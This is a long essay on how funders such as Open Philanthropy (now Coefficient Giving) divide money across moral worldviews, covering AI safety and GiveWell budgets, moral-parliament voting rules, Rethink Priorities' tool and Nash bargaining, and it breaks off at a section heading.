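In January 2018, Open Philanthropy gave its first rough figures for dividing its money between buckets. It expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for long-termist work and about 10% for what it called straightforward charity. It expected policy work and scientific research to each get at least $50 million a year for five years or more, and farm animal welfare to get a substantial but unspecified amount. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Staff would write down their preferred splits and discuss the differences, but the two donors would make the final decision.

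### Where the 2018 numbers came from

Only the long-termist share depended mainly on a moral view, and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the plan, didn't base even that share on his credence alone. He leaned against giving much weight to bringing future people into existence, but he thought there was "easily over" a 10% chance that he would eventually decide preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than counting only the lives saved today would imply. He also thought that AI had created unusually good chances to affect the long-run future and that other philanthropists were neglecting them. The long-termist share was therefore likely to be at least half the money, even though he doubted the view behind it.

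Karnofsky supported this with an imagined deal. Before learning much about the dangers ahead, a long-termist and a near-termist might agree that long-termists will get extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years turns out to be above some level, and near-termists will get it if the risk is below some lower level. A funder that now knows more about the risk can act as though the two had made this deal. Open Philanthropy called this a fairness agreement, but gave no figure for either level and was unsure how to identify such agreements in practice.

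The 10% for straightforward charity was for giving that plainly aims to help people in need, which in practice meant charities recommended by GiveWell. It had little to do with credence in a worldview. A near-termist bucket would not necessarily fund these charities, since something harder to explain might rank higher by near-termist standards. Karnofsky thought that a version of himself less steeped in AI risk would distrust a funder that gave such charities nothing. Other board members didn't generally share that reasoning, but they worried about self-deception if all the organisation's work was highly ambitious. Karnofsky thought less than 1% would be too little and more than 50% too much, at least if other grants seemed likely to do far more good.

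The minimums for science and policy were practical too. Karnofsky thought it would take about $50 million a year to attract top scientific advisers and fund a reasonable variety of research. He also thought that if the organisation funded only animal causes, its hopes of influencing other philanthropists would depend on a few small, unusual fields. If it funded only long-termist causes, it could hardly ever observe its own impact, so it would struggle to learn from its mistakes or build a track record. These are good reasons for a foundation to run several programmes, but they give little guidance on how much money each moral view deserves.

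The percentages also applied to capital, which the donors would spend over many years. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported that the organisation had decided to hold more money in reserve while it became more confident in its priorities. It expected to recommend large sums for long-termist work, but that work was generally less ready to use more funding. GiveWell's recommendations could therefore receive about $70 million in 2018, a large part of that year's grants, without departing from the plan.

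### Four worldviews and no formula

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work with other donors. It now lists four worldviews. The global health and wellbeing worldview generally favours evidence and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. The global catastrophic risk worldview focuses on preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. The scientific and technological progress worldview favours improvements in research and innovation that compound over time, and the animal-inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

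This list depends less on population ethics than the 2018 one. Long-termism, as Karnofsky defined it, required giving at least some weight to creating happy future people. The catastrophic-risk worldview doesn't, since someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent a disaster that would kill them. Science, which was a practical addition in 2018, is now a worldview of its own, and straightforward charity is no longer listed separately. The new categories reflect beliefs about evidence and how change happens as well as moral values.

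Coefficient Giving weights these worldviews by credibility, without claiming to have a precise formula. In 2018 it expected its allocations to become more detailed and confident as its giving grew, but its current statement gives no percentages.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar spent within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. He added that it still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Equalising returns across worldviews requires a common scale, which the organisation doubts exists, so it seems to compare returns where it can and rely on judgement elsewhere.

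### The current sums

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, although Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. Biosecurity grants grew from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

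Funding for GiveWell's recommendations changed even faster. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put the 2026 commitment at a little over 10% of expected giving and linked it to the 2018 idea of straightforward charity. Seven months later, the organisation raised the commitment to $1 billion.

The 2018 categories don't match the current ones exactly, but comparing catastrophic-risk work with GiveWell's recommendations shows roughly how the balance has moved.

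| | AI and biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 plan (share of capital) | at least 50%, for all long-termist work | about 10% | at least 5 to 1 |
| 2025 | $416 million | about $100 million | about 4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1.15 billion | $1 billion | slightly over 1 to 1 |

The GiveWell figure for 2025 is the yearly average of a three-year, $300 million commitment. AI and biosecurity made up about 40% of all giving that year, somewhat below the 2018 target, but the AI figure may leave out policy grants and other long-termist work.

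The 2026 figures are commitments, some of which will take years to pay out. For example, Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, is due more than $70 million over two years. This may explain why the sums in the table exceed the $2 billion that the organisation was on track to give this year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

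### Why the GiveWell commitment grew

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the change a one-off surge, and attributes it mainly to an expectation that Good Ventures and other funders will have much more to give in future. The change did not come from a new view about ethics. If many donors will soon be competing to fund the same health programmes, money probably saves more lives now than later. Grantees also need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

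Beliefs about AI played a smaller part. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures expect that transformative AI, if humanity handles it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. The buckets aren't independent, because one forecast about AI can increase current spending on both AI safety and malaria.

Because of diminishing returns, the surge has made the organisation less selective. Its health programme used to require a grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and it now accepts $100. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell similarly lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness from eight times its benchmark to six.

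Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, disagree about whether worldview diversification is a further reason to fund GiveWell's recommendations. Berger sees modest extra value in having these safer, better-evidenced grants alongside the organisation's riskier ones, while Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture that benefit. Both accept that the main aim is to equalise returns between GiveWell's grants and Coefficient Giving's own health grants, so funding for GiveWell's recommendations is no longer a fixed 10% share.

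The split also depends on staff capacity. GiveWell can allocate a large sum with little work from Coefficient Giving's staff, whereas the AI and biosecurity team is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time. A single year's budget is therefore poor evidence of how much credence the organisation has in each worldview.

### Moral views within the AI budget

Coefficient Giving's main AI programme, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, deals with potential catastrophic risks. The organisation diversifies its AI work, but its published reasons are about facts and strategy. Berger wrote in the CEO letter that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. Most of its AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across different dates when transformative AI might arrive, while one team plans specifically for it to arrive within a few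 years. This diversification does not give separate budgets to the total view, the present-people view and a suffering-focused view.

People with a present-people view lose least from this arrangement, because they too want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Their priorities also get some separate funding. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers $10–30 million for work on how AI could change health and poverty, and leaves catastrophic risks to the main AI fund. Projects might prepare clinical trials and regulators in poor countries for a large number of AI-designed treatments, or help governments whose tax revenue falls as AI replaces workers.

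That is at most 3% of the AI safety money expected in 2026, though the regular health budget also pays for AI tools. This kind of work helps people benefit from AI without necessarily speeding up the most dangerous systems. It is therefore less likely than the medical AI programme in the $100 million example to undo the work of the catastrophic-risk bucket.

Suffering-focused projects have no bucket of their own. In 2018, Karnofsky raised the possibility that a long-termist might devote everything to preventing a huge future full of suffering, but called this "a much narrower target to hit than reducing the odds of human extinction". He proposed judging long-termist grants by whether they made an enlightened, capable and robust civilisation more likely. The current phrase "extraordinary harm" could include suffering on an astronomical scale. But projects to prevent such suffering still compete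 for the same money as work to prevent extinction, which a grantmaker who mostly values humanity's survival will often prefer.

Research on AI welfare (whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so) is even harder to assign to a worldview, because the animal-inclusive worldview covers animals and the catastrophic-risk worldview is mostly about dangers to humanity. When Berger announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious), he said the organisation was still working out where that work belonged.

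### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Before that announcement, in June 2024, Good Ventures said it would leave a handful of smaller areas within its existing causes and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In 2023, it had funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so 5% would be about $29 million a year.

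The areas Good Ventures withdrew from included wild animals and farmed invertebrates. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reports that Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund wild animal welfare. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, a commenter writing on behalf of Rethink Priorities said that funding for the two areas had supported much of the organization's work over the previous 18 months, including research on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect work through 2026.

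Accounts differ on whether digital minds were among the areas Good Ventures stopped funding. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the post sharing the foundation's decision, Berger gave digital minds as an example of a possible new area that it would not fund. A commenter below the post listed them among the areas it was leaving, along with wild animals, invertebrates and gene editing. In its comment, Rethink Priorities estimated, speculatively, that it had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience because of the change. Berger's account is the closest to the decision, and suggests that Good Ventures declined to open a new programme. Either way, the result for researchers hoping for a grant was much the same until the policy changed in 2025.

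On the forum, Moskovitz mainly cited limits other than money. He thought that unusual causes used up attention, energy and reputation, that Good Ventures should devote more of those resources to AI safety for now, and that other donors should fund some of the rest. This concern is reasonable for someone who has to defend every grant in public, but it doesn't come from any of the worldviews. A wild animal project could therefore be the best available grant under the animal-inclusive worldview and still get nothing.

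Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine agents that each own a share of the money. A worldview whose bucket needs one donor's consent is in a weaker position, because it has a budget only while the donor agrees and only for projects the donor will accept. A cut that is small for the foundation can also be very large for a field with few other funders.

The same control helped AI safety. Tuna told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she did not at first feel the urgency of AI risk as her colleagues did, and came to share it partly by trusting the people closest to the work. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists took it seriously. The field would probably have grown more slowly if Open Philanthropy's donors had funded only causes they found intuitive.

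More donors would make the buckets less fragile. Coefficient Giving said in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it wanted global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly so that the field could cope if one changed course. The argument is stronger for AI welfare and wild animals, which have far fewer funders. Good Ventures still supplied up to about 80% of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, and it is also the source of the current surge in health funding.

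### The $100 million example

The same two problems can arise in the invented example, where the suffering-focused bucket has $20 million. If the donors refuse to pay for research on AI-caused suffering because it would be hard to defend in public, the money stays in the bucket and goes to incident reporting, the next-best project. If the funder never creates a suffering-focused bucket, it divides the whole budget between the other two views in proportion to their credences, giving $62.5 million to alignment research and $37.5 million to medical AI.

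| Allocation | Total view | Present-people view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three-way split | 370 | 440 | 100 |
| Donors veto suffering research | 430 | 540 | −40 |
| No suffering-focused bucket | 437.5 | 550 | −125 |

In both cases, the total view and the present-people view do better than under the original split, and better than if all the money went to incident reporting (400 and 500). The suffering-focused view does worse than if the funder had spent nothing, because the remaining grants no longer make up for the harm that alignment research does on that view. Neither of the other two views, taken alone, gives a reason to oppose the veto or to add the missing bucket.

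The negative totals depend on the suffering-focused view's score of −2 for alignment research. If that score were +1, the view's totals would be 250 under the original split, 110 with the veto and 62.5 without the bucket. The last two are less than half of the first, but by that view's scoring both would still be better than leaving the money unspent.

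## The moral parliament: giving worldviews seats and votes

A bucket gives a worldview control over its own share of the money but no say in the rest. In the $100 million example, this lets the medical AI programme cancel part of the alignment work. It also lets two worldviews gain from a decision that leaves the third worse off than if the funder had spent nothing. A moral parliament instead gives every worldview a say in the whole budget. The funder imagines an assembly whose delegates represent its worldviews, works out what they would decide, and acts on the decision.

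### A vote disguised as a lottery

Bostrom (2009) sketched the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, while working on moral uncertainty with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote. Bostrom said the metaphor seemed roughly right.

In the post's example, a person gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The parliament mostly chooses whatever is best for that person, but the utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the few they care about most. So the person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly.

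Ordinary majority rule would prevent this bargain, because delegates with 90% of the seats can win every vote without help. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates expect a lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Each vote then changes the odds, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions for the minority's votes. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, without the delegates knowing, so nobody has to act on an unlucky draw.

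In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the proposal and named the voting rule proportional chances voting. Before each vote, delegates can trade their votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. The aim is to find options that all sides like almost as much as getting their own way.

Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the lottery never takes place. A single donor can still use the trick, because imaginary delegates can't notice. A foundation that asked staff to represent different worldviews would probably have to hold a real lottery or accept majority rule. Its staff could also exaggerate their preferences to get a better deal, a problem that a single donor would face only through self-deception.

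### Following the likeliest view

The simplest alternative to a parliament is My Favourite Theory, under which the funder acts on the worldview it considers most likely to be right and ignores the others. Newberry and Ord compare it to a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power.

Suppose Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie, even though Kira is 60% sure that eating it is wrong. A related rule, My Favourite Option, recommends the option most likely to be permissible. Here that is the linguine, which two views with a combined credence of 50% allow.

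Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but no delegate strongly objects to it, whereas three of the four parties would bargain hard against the pork pie.

My Favourite Theory also depends on how finely someone divides their moral views. Suppose a person has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so the person would follow egoism, even if all ten versions agree about what to do.

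The funder in the $100 million example could make the same mistake. Its favourite is the total view, with a credence of 0.5, so the rule gives everything to alignment research. But suppose the funder splits the total view into two versions, each with a credence of 0.25, that disagree only about something irrelevant to AI. Its favourite is now the present-people view, at 0.3, so the whole budget goes to medical AI, which is worth −500 on both versions of the total view. A parliament avoids this problem because delegates for the two versions would vote the same way.

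### Voting on the $100 million

The invented funder's parliament has 100 seats: 50 for the total view, 30 for the present-people view and 20 for the suffering-focused view. Suppose for now that the delegates vote honestly, make no deals, and must spend the whole budget on one project.

A majority vote between alignment research and incident reporting ends in a 50–50 tie, with the total view's delegates voting for alignment research and all the others for incident reporting. Shifting one seat would decide where the whole $100 million goes, changing the outcome by 600 points on the total view and 500 on the suffering-focused view. The funder would have to know its credence in the total view to within one percentage point, and nobody knows their moral credences that precisely.

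With all four projects on the ballot, the result depends on the voting rule:

- **Plurality voting** gives each delegate one vote, and the project with the most votes wins. Alignment research gets 50, medical AI 30 and suffering research 20. Incident reporting is every view's second choice and gets nothing.
- **Ranked-choice voting** eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those votes to each delegate's next choice, and repeats until one project has more than half. Incident reporting goes out first, followed by suffering research. The suffering-focused delegates prefer medical AI (0) to alignment research (−2), so those two projects tie at 50 votes each.
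- **Approval voting** lets delegates vote for every project they find acceptable. If any positive score is acceptable, incident reporting wins with 100 votes to alignment research's 80. If a project must score at least half as much as a view's favourite, alignment research wins by 80 votes to 30.
- **The Borda count**, in the version that Rethink Priorities describes, gives a project a point for every project a delegate ranks below it and takes one away for every project ranked above it. Incident reporting averages 1 point per delegate and alignment research 0.6.

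The next table shows what happens to the winner if one seat moves between the total view and the present-people view.

| Rule | Total view has 49 seats | 50 seats | 51 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Plurality | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Majority vote, alignment against incident reporting | Incident reporting | Tie | Alignment |
| Ranked choice | Medical AI | Alignment and medical AI tie | Alignment |
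| Approval, any positive score | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting |
| Approval, at least half the favourite's score | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |
| Borda count | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting |

Ranked choice gives the strangest result. If the total view has 49 seats, medical AI wins the whole budget, although incident reporting would beat it by 69 votes to 31 in a direct contest. Rethink Priorities warns that the rule can eliminate an option that everyone ranks second before it can pick up support.

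Approval voting has the opposite fault. If half the delegates consider one option merely acceptable and 45% consider another by far the best, the acceptable option wins. This may suit a funder that wants to avoid serious moral objections, but it is a poor way to find the exceptional grants that philanthropists often want.

### What the lottery changes

If the delegates expect a lottery and make no deals, alignment research has a 50% chance of winning, medical AI 30% and suffering research 20%. With constant returns, the expected values match those of the budget split: 370 on the total view, 440 on the present-people view and 100 on the suffering-focused view. But the delegates can see that incident reporting would yield 400, 500 and 300. If they all agree to vote for it, they avoid the problem of separate buckets funding projects that undo one another's work.

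Expecting a lottery changes delegates' choices most when one view has a majority. Suppose the total view has 51 seats and the present-people view has 29. Under majority rule, the total view's delegates can secure 1,000 points by voting for alignment research, so they have no reason to negotiate. If they expect a lottery, voting for alignment research is worth only 385 points to them, partly because medical AI might win. They would then prefer a deal on incident reporting, which is worth 400.

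Those delegates give up 600 points because the funder has misled them about the voting rule. Accepting that loss may be a fair way to respect the views that make up the other 49% of the funder's credence, but someone who believes the total view could reasonably object.

If the talks fail, the minority loses out instead, because each delegate votes for their favourite and alignment research, with the most votes, gets the whole budget. With the original split of 50, 30 and 20 seats, the suffering-focused view gets −200 instead of the expected 100.

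Proportional chances voting also does not determine which deal the delegates will make. They could spend $20 million on alignment research and $80 million on incident reporting, which would give the three views 520, 480 and 200 points. All three do better than under the lottery, but the total view prefers this deal, while the other two would rather spend everything on incident reporting. Choosing between such deals requires a theory of bargaining, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the weighted product of the parties' gains.

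### Stakes and compromise

Newberry and Ord see resistance to fanaticism as one of the parliament's main advantages. A worldview's credence determines how many delegates it has, and a worldview that implies enormous stakes gets no extra delegates. The most its delegates can do is concentrate their influence on the issues that matter most under that worldview.

The funder in the earlier example has 0.99 credence in the present-people view and 0.01 in the total view. Under expected choiceworthiness, multiplying the total view's scores by 1,000 was enough to make alignment research win. In a parliament, the total view has one delegate out of 100, whatever its scores. That delegate has a 1% chance of controlling the budget and could trade it for about $1 million of alignment research. A funder who is 99% sure that future people's lives don't count has a good reason not to let them determine the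 whole budget, though a believer in the total view may find $1 million absurdly little if trillions of lives depend on the work.

Another argument concerns compromise. Suppose one option scores 10 on one view and 0 on another, a second option has the opposite scores, and a third scores 4 on both. Maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects the third option, because its weighted average is always 4 while the better of the other two averages at least 5. Even if the compromise scored 6 on both views, it would win only when each view had between 40% and 60% of the weight. Newberry and Ord think many people would prefer the compromise when each extreme option is barely acceptable on one of the views. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can reply that if the scores are comparable, choosing 4 over an average of 5 gives up value.

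The parliament's most serious theoretical problem comes from voting. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B by two to one, B beats C and C beats A, so the parliament's preferences form a cycle.

Deciding on grants one at a time can also leave every view worse off. For example, suppose three equally represented views vote on three grants. Each grant gives 1 point to two of the views and takes 3 points from the third, which is a different view each time. Every grant passes by two votes to one, and every view ends up with −1, whereas rejecting all three grants would have left each view at 0.

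Considering every decision together would solve this problem, but no funder can foresee every grant it might make. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes matter and the options are fairly clear. For example, a foundation could hold one session for its annual AI budget, but delegates still couldn't make trades between one year and the next.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a method that resists fanaticism will almost unavoidably be intransitive. The philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that every approach to empirical uncertainty is too reckless, too timid, or intransitive. They add that political theorists have never agreed on the best design for a parliament, so fully specifying a moral parliament might first require solving the problem of ideal government.

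### Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities built an online version of the parliament, which Shiller (2024), in *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*, announced that July. The user chooses worldviews, gives each a number of delegates, selects projects, and picks a method for reaching a decision. The software handles the rest as follows:

1. It describes each worldview by how much importance, from 0 to 1, the view gives to different beneficiaries, to present and future individuals, to creating good or preventing harm, and to values such as pleasure, flourishing and justice. Each view also has an attitude to risk.
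2. It describes each project by how its benefits divide among those categories. One project might send 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals.
3. It gives each project a scale, meaning the value it would probably create if it succeeded and someone fully valued everything it did. The software adjusts this for the chances of failure, extreme success and backfiring.
4. It combines these numbers into a score for each project on each worldview, and feeds the scores into the chosen method.

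The tool's Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse. On Rethink Priorities' website, Total Welfarist Consequentialism gives 137 points to a project called Lawyers for Chickens, 113 to one that prevents pandemics, 54 to a tuberculosis project and 0 to Artists without Borders.

Most of the methods compare ways of dividing the budget among several projects. By default, the value of a project grows with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice as much good. As a result, even My Favourite Theory leads to a divided budget. With square-root returns in the $100 million example, the best split under the total view would be about 85% for alignment research, 14% for incident reporting and 1% for suffering research.

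Delegates using approval voting accept any division that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. The threshold affects the outcome. In the $100 million example with constant returns and an 80% threshold, no division satisfies more than one of the three worldviews, so the total view wins with its 50 seats. In the tool, ranked-choice and Borda voting always give the whole budget to a single project.

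### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities tested the tool on a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology (an ethics of duties and rules) and the rest with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values avoiding suffering but not attaining pleasure.

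The modellers gave two-thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism. A quarter of those seats went to negative versions, so strongly suffering-focused views had about a sixth of the parliament. Two views that count present and future individuals equally received the largest shares. Egalitarianism also received many seats, to represent people who focus on how humans treat animals. This allocation required judgement, because the survey recorded the view each person identified with most, not their credences.

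The parliament chose among nine of the tool's 19 invented projects: three in global health and development, three in animal welfare, and three against global catastrophes, including one on AI.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Funds shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Gives everything to shrimp welfare |
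| Approval voting | Spreads money widely, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace, which splits the budget by seats | Spreads money most widely |
| Nash bargaining | Gives almost the same result as the moral marketplace |

With the same delegates and scores, the AI project shares the money with shrimp welfare under expected choiceworthiness but gets nothing under ranked choice. Expected choiceworthiness favours both projects because their stakes are enormous under some worldviews, while ranked choice favours shrimp welfare because it ranks near the top under many. The modellers found the same general pattern without diminishing returns, so the square-root assumption does not explain the disagreement.

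The results are better evidence about the methods than about what effective altruists should fund. The modellers had to invent the projects, and they chose the default scales partly to produce intuitive rankings. A ranking that looks sensible therefore provides little independent support for the scores behind it.

### Raising the stakes tenfold

Another test shows how sensitive the results are to those scales. The Cassandra Fund is an invented project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety legislation passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of the shrimp project, but no worldview ranks it first. In a parliament that represents every worldview equally, it does badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

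When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favoured the project. It also did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting. A worldview that counts only people alive now gives no weight to the value the project would create for future generations, so increasing that value can't win its approval. Under expected choiceworthiness, however, a few worldviews with much larger scores can outweigh it.

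It is easy to get scale wrong by a factor of ten when valuing the far future, because the estimate depends on how long civilisation will last, how good people's lives will be, and how much credit one project deserves for a future that many others helped to protect. Rethink Priorities also found that if the Cassandra Fund had no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews would rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. If the scale is set high enough, almost every worldview ranks even Artists without Borders first.

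Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* warns that small changes to the list of projects can also radically alter the results. In the $100 million example, if the funder adds another alignment project that every view ranks just below the original, the winner under the Borda count changes from incident reporting to the original. The new project gives the total view's delegates one more option to rank above incident reporting, so the original alignment project wins by 1.6 points to 1.

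The modellers discussed the tool's numbers for many hours and struggled to agree on them. They also doubt that scores suit every moral theory. Deontologists may care more about which actions are permissible than about how much value those actions produce, and might behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament. For example, a deontologist might refuse to fund an AI project that deceives the public, however much good it would do, while a consequentialist would weigh the deception against that good.

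### From the tool to real grants

In a request for funding to simplify the tool, Rethink Priorities reported that donor advisers were interested in using it but found it too complex for their clients. Rethink Priorities proposed adding a short quiz about users' values. Its *2025 results* lists later versions for healthcare, global health charities, animal species and movement building.

The movement-building version, described in Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, includes AI safety projects but mostly models disagreements about strategy. For example, delegates who want a mass movement debate those who want a small group devoted mainly to AI safety. They choose among projects such as AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into the field. Rethink Priorities lacked reliable data on how well such projects work. It offered this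 parliament as a template and did not endorse its conclusions.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which allocates donations using a model that builds on the parliament and the organisation's earlier research. The model scored eight charitable funds on 14 worldviews and combined the results using nine methods. The recipients include the Frontier AI Fund. It gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months for work such as research, field-building and advocacy on advanced AI, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

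The Cross-Cause Fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round (Nenadov Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*). This is good evidence that donors will trust such a model with their money, but it does not show that the model chooses better grants than a person would. The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million, which the model allocates in steps of $2 million, so the whole first round was smaller than one step. Diminishing returns can't justify much of the split for so small a sum, unless donors see their gifts as part of a far larger pool.

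Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a newer version with six methods. The organisation gives each method a credence, as it does each worldview, and averages their recommendations. This avoids relying on one voting rule, but somebody still has to choose the methods and their weights. A forum commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds favoured animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the choice of methods was one of his own contributions. He argued that publishing the assumptions lets critics challenge specific choices.

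The fund's measurements also limit what its worldviews can disagree about. At launch, the model scored funds that work on catastrophic risks by the expected years of life they save. A suffering-focused worldview can give those years less weight, but the measure does not separately count AI-caused suffering that a grant prevents or makes more likely. The disagreement over near misses in AI alignment therefore barely affects the calculation, however many delegates a suffering-focused view has.

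## Bargaining between worldviews

The delegates in a moral parliament could also settle everything by making deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, drop the voting and treat moral uncertainty purely as a bargaining problem. The parties are the moral theories in which the decision-maker has some credence. If talks fail, the outcome is the disagreement point, so no party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than that.

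Usually many deals pass this test, so a theory of bargaining has to pick one. In the $100 million example, spending everything on incident reporting beats the budget split (370, 440 and 100) on every view, and so does spending $80 million on incident reporting and $20 million on alignment research.

### The weighted Nash formula

The standard rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, which selects the option a that maximises

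N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ,

where uᵢ(a) is the score of option a on view i, dᵢ is that view's score at the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the funder's credence in the view. Each bracket is one view's gain from the deal. Because the formula multiplies the gains, a deal that gives any view no gain at all scores zero, however well the others do.

The same option also maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so the formula compares percentage changes in each view's gain. A 1% increase for a view with a credence of 0.5 offsets a 2.5% decrease for a view with a credence of 0.2.

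As Kaczmarek and colleagues explain, Nash's original, unweighted rule is the only one that meets four conditions. First, rescaling a party's scores does not change which deal is chosen. Second, no other available deal is better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the rest. Third, parties in identical positions get identical results. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. The weighted version gives up the third condition so that it can weight parties by credence.

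### Bargaining over the $100 million

If the budget split is the disagreement point, the formula allocates about $21.7 million to alignment research and $78.3 million to incident reporting. This allocation is worth 530 on the total view, 478 on the present-people view and 192 on the suffering-focused view, so the gains over the split are about 160, 38 and 92.

Moving another $1 million from incident reporting to alignment would not improve the result. The total view would gain 6 points, or 3.75% of its 160, which counts for 1.87 after multiplying by its credence of 0.5. Weighted the same way, the present-people view's loss of 1 point, or 2.6% of its 38, counts for 0.78, and the suffering-focused view's loss of 5 points, or 5.5% of its 92, counts for 1.09. The two losses add up to 1.87, which equals the gain, so moving money in the opposite direction would not help either. Spending on either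 of the other two projects would also lower the product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several other disagreement points. One is doing nothing, which is also the baseline for the unanimity screen. Another is the anti-utopia point, which assigns each view its worst score among the available options. In the example, that is −500 on the total view (if all the money goes to medical AI), 0 on the present-people view (if it all goes to suffering research) and −200 on the suffering-focused view (if it all goes to alignment). A third is a lottery between the views, with each view's chance equal to its credence. Its expected scores here are the same as those of the budget split.

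| Disagreement point | Alignment research | Suffering research | Incident reporting | Scores on the total, present-people and suffering-focused views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget split | $21.7M | $0 | $78.3M | 530, 478, 192 |
| Nothing spent | $34.0M | $12.8M | $53.3M | 566, 402, 219 |
| Each view's worst outcome | $16.2M | $0 | $83.8M | 497, 484, 219 |

All three bargains avoid the extremes of the unanimity screen and expected choiceworthiness. Each funds some alignment research but leaves the suffering-focused view well above zero.

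Multiplying every suffering-focused score by ten raises suffering research's expected choiceworthiness to 20.5 per $1 million, against 9.5 for incident reporting and 2.2 for alignment. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would then move all $100 million from alignment to suffering research. The Nash allocation doesn't change, because the suffering-focused view's gains are ten times as large under every possible deal. This multiplies every product of gains by the same number, so the ranking of deals stays the same.

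### Copies of a view and tiny credences

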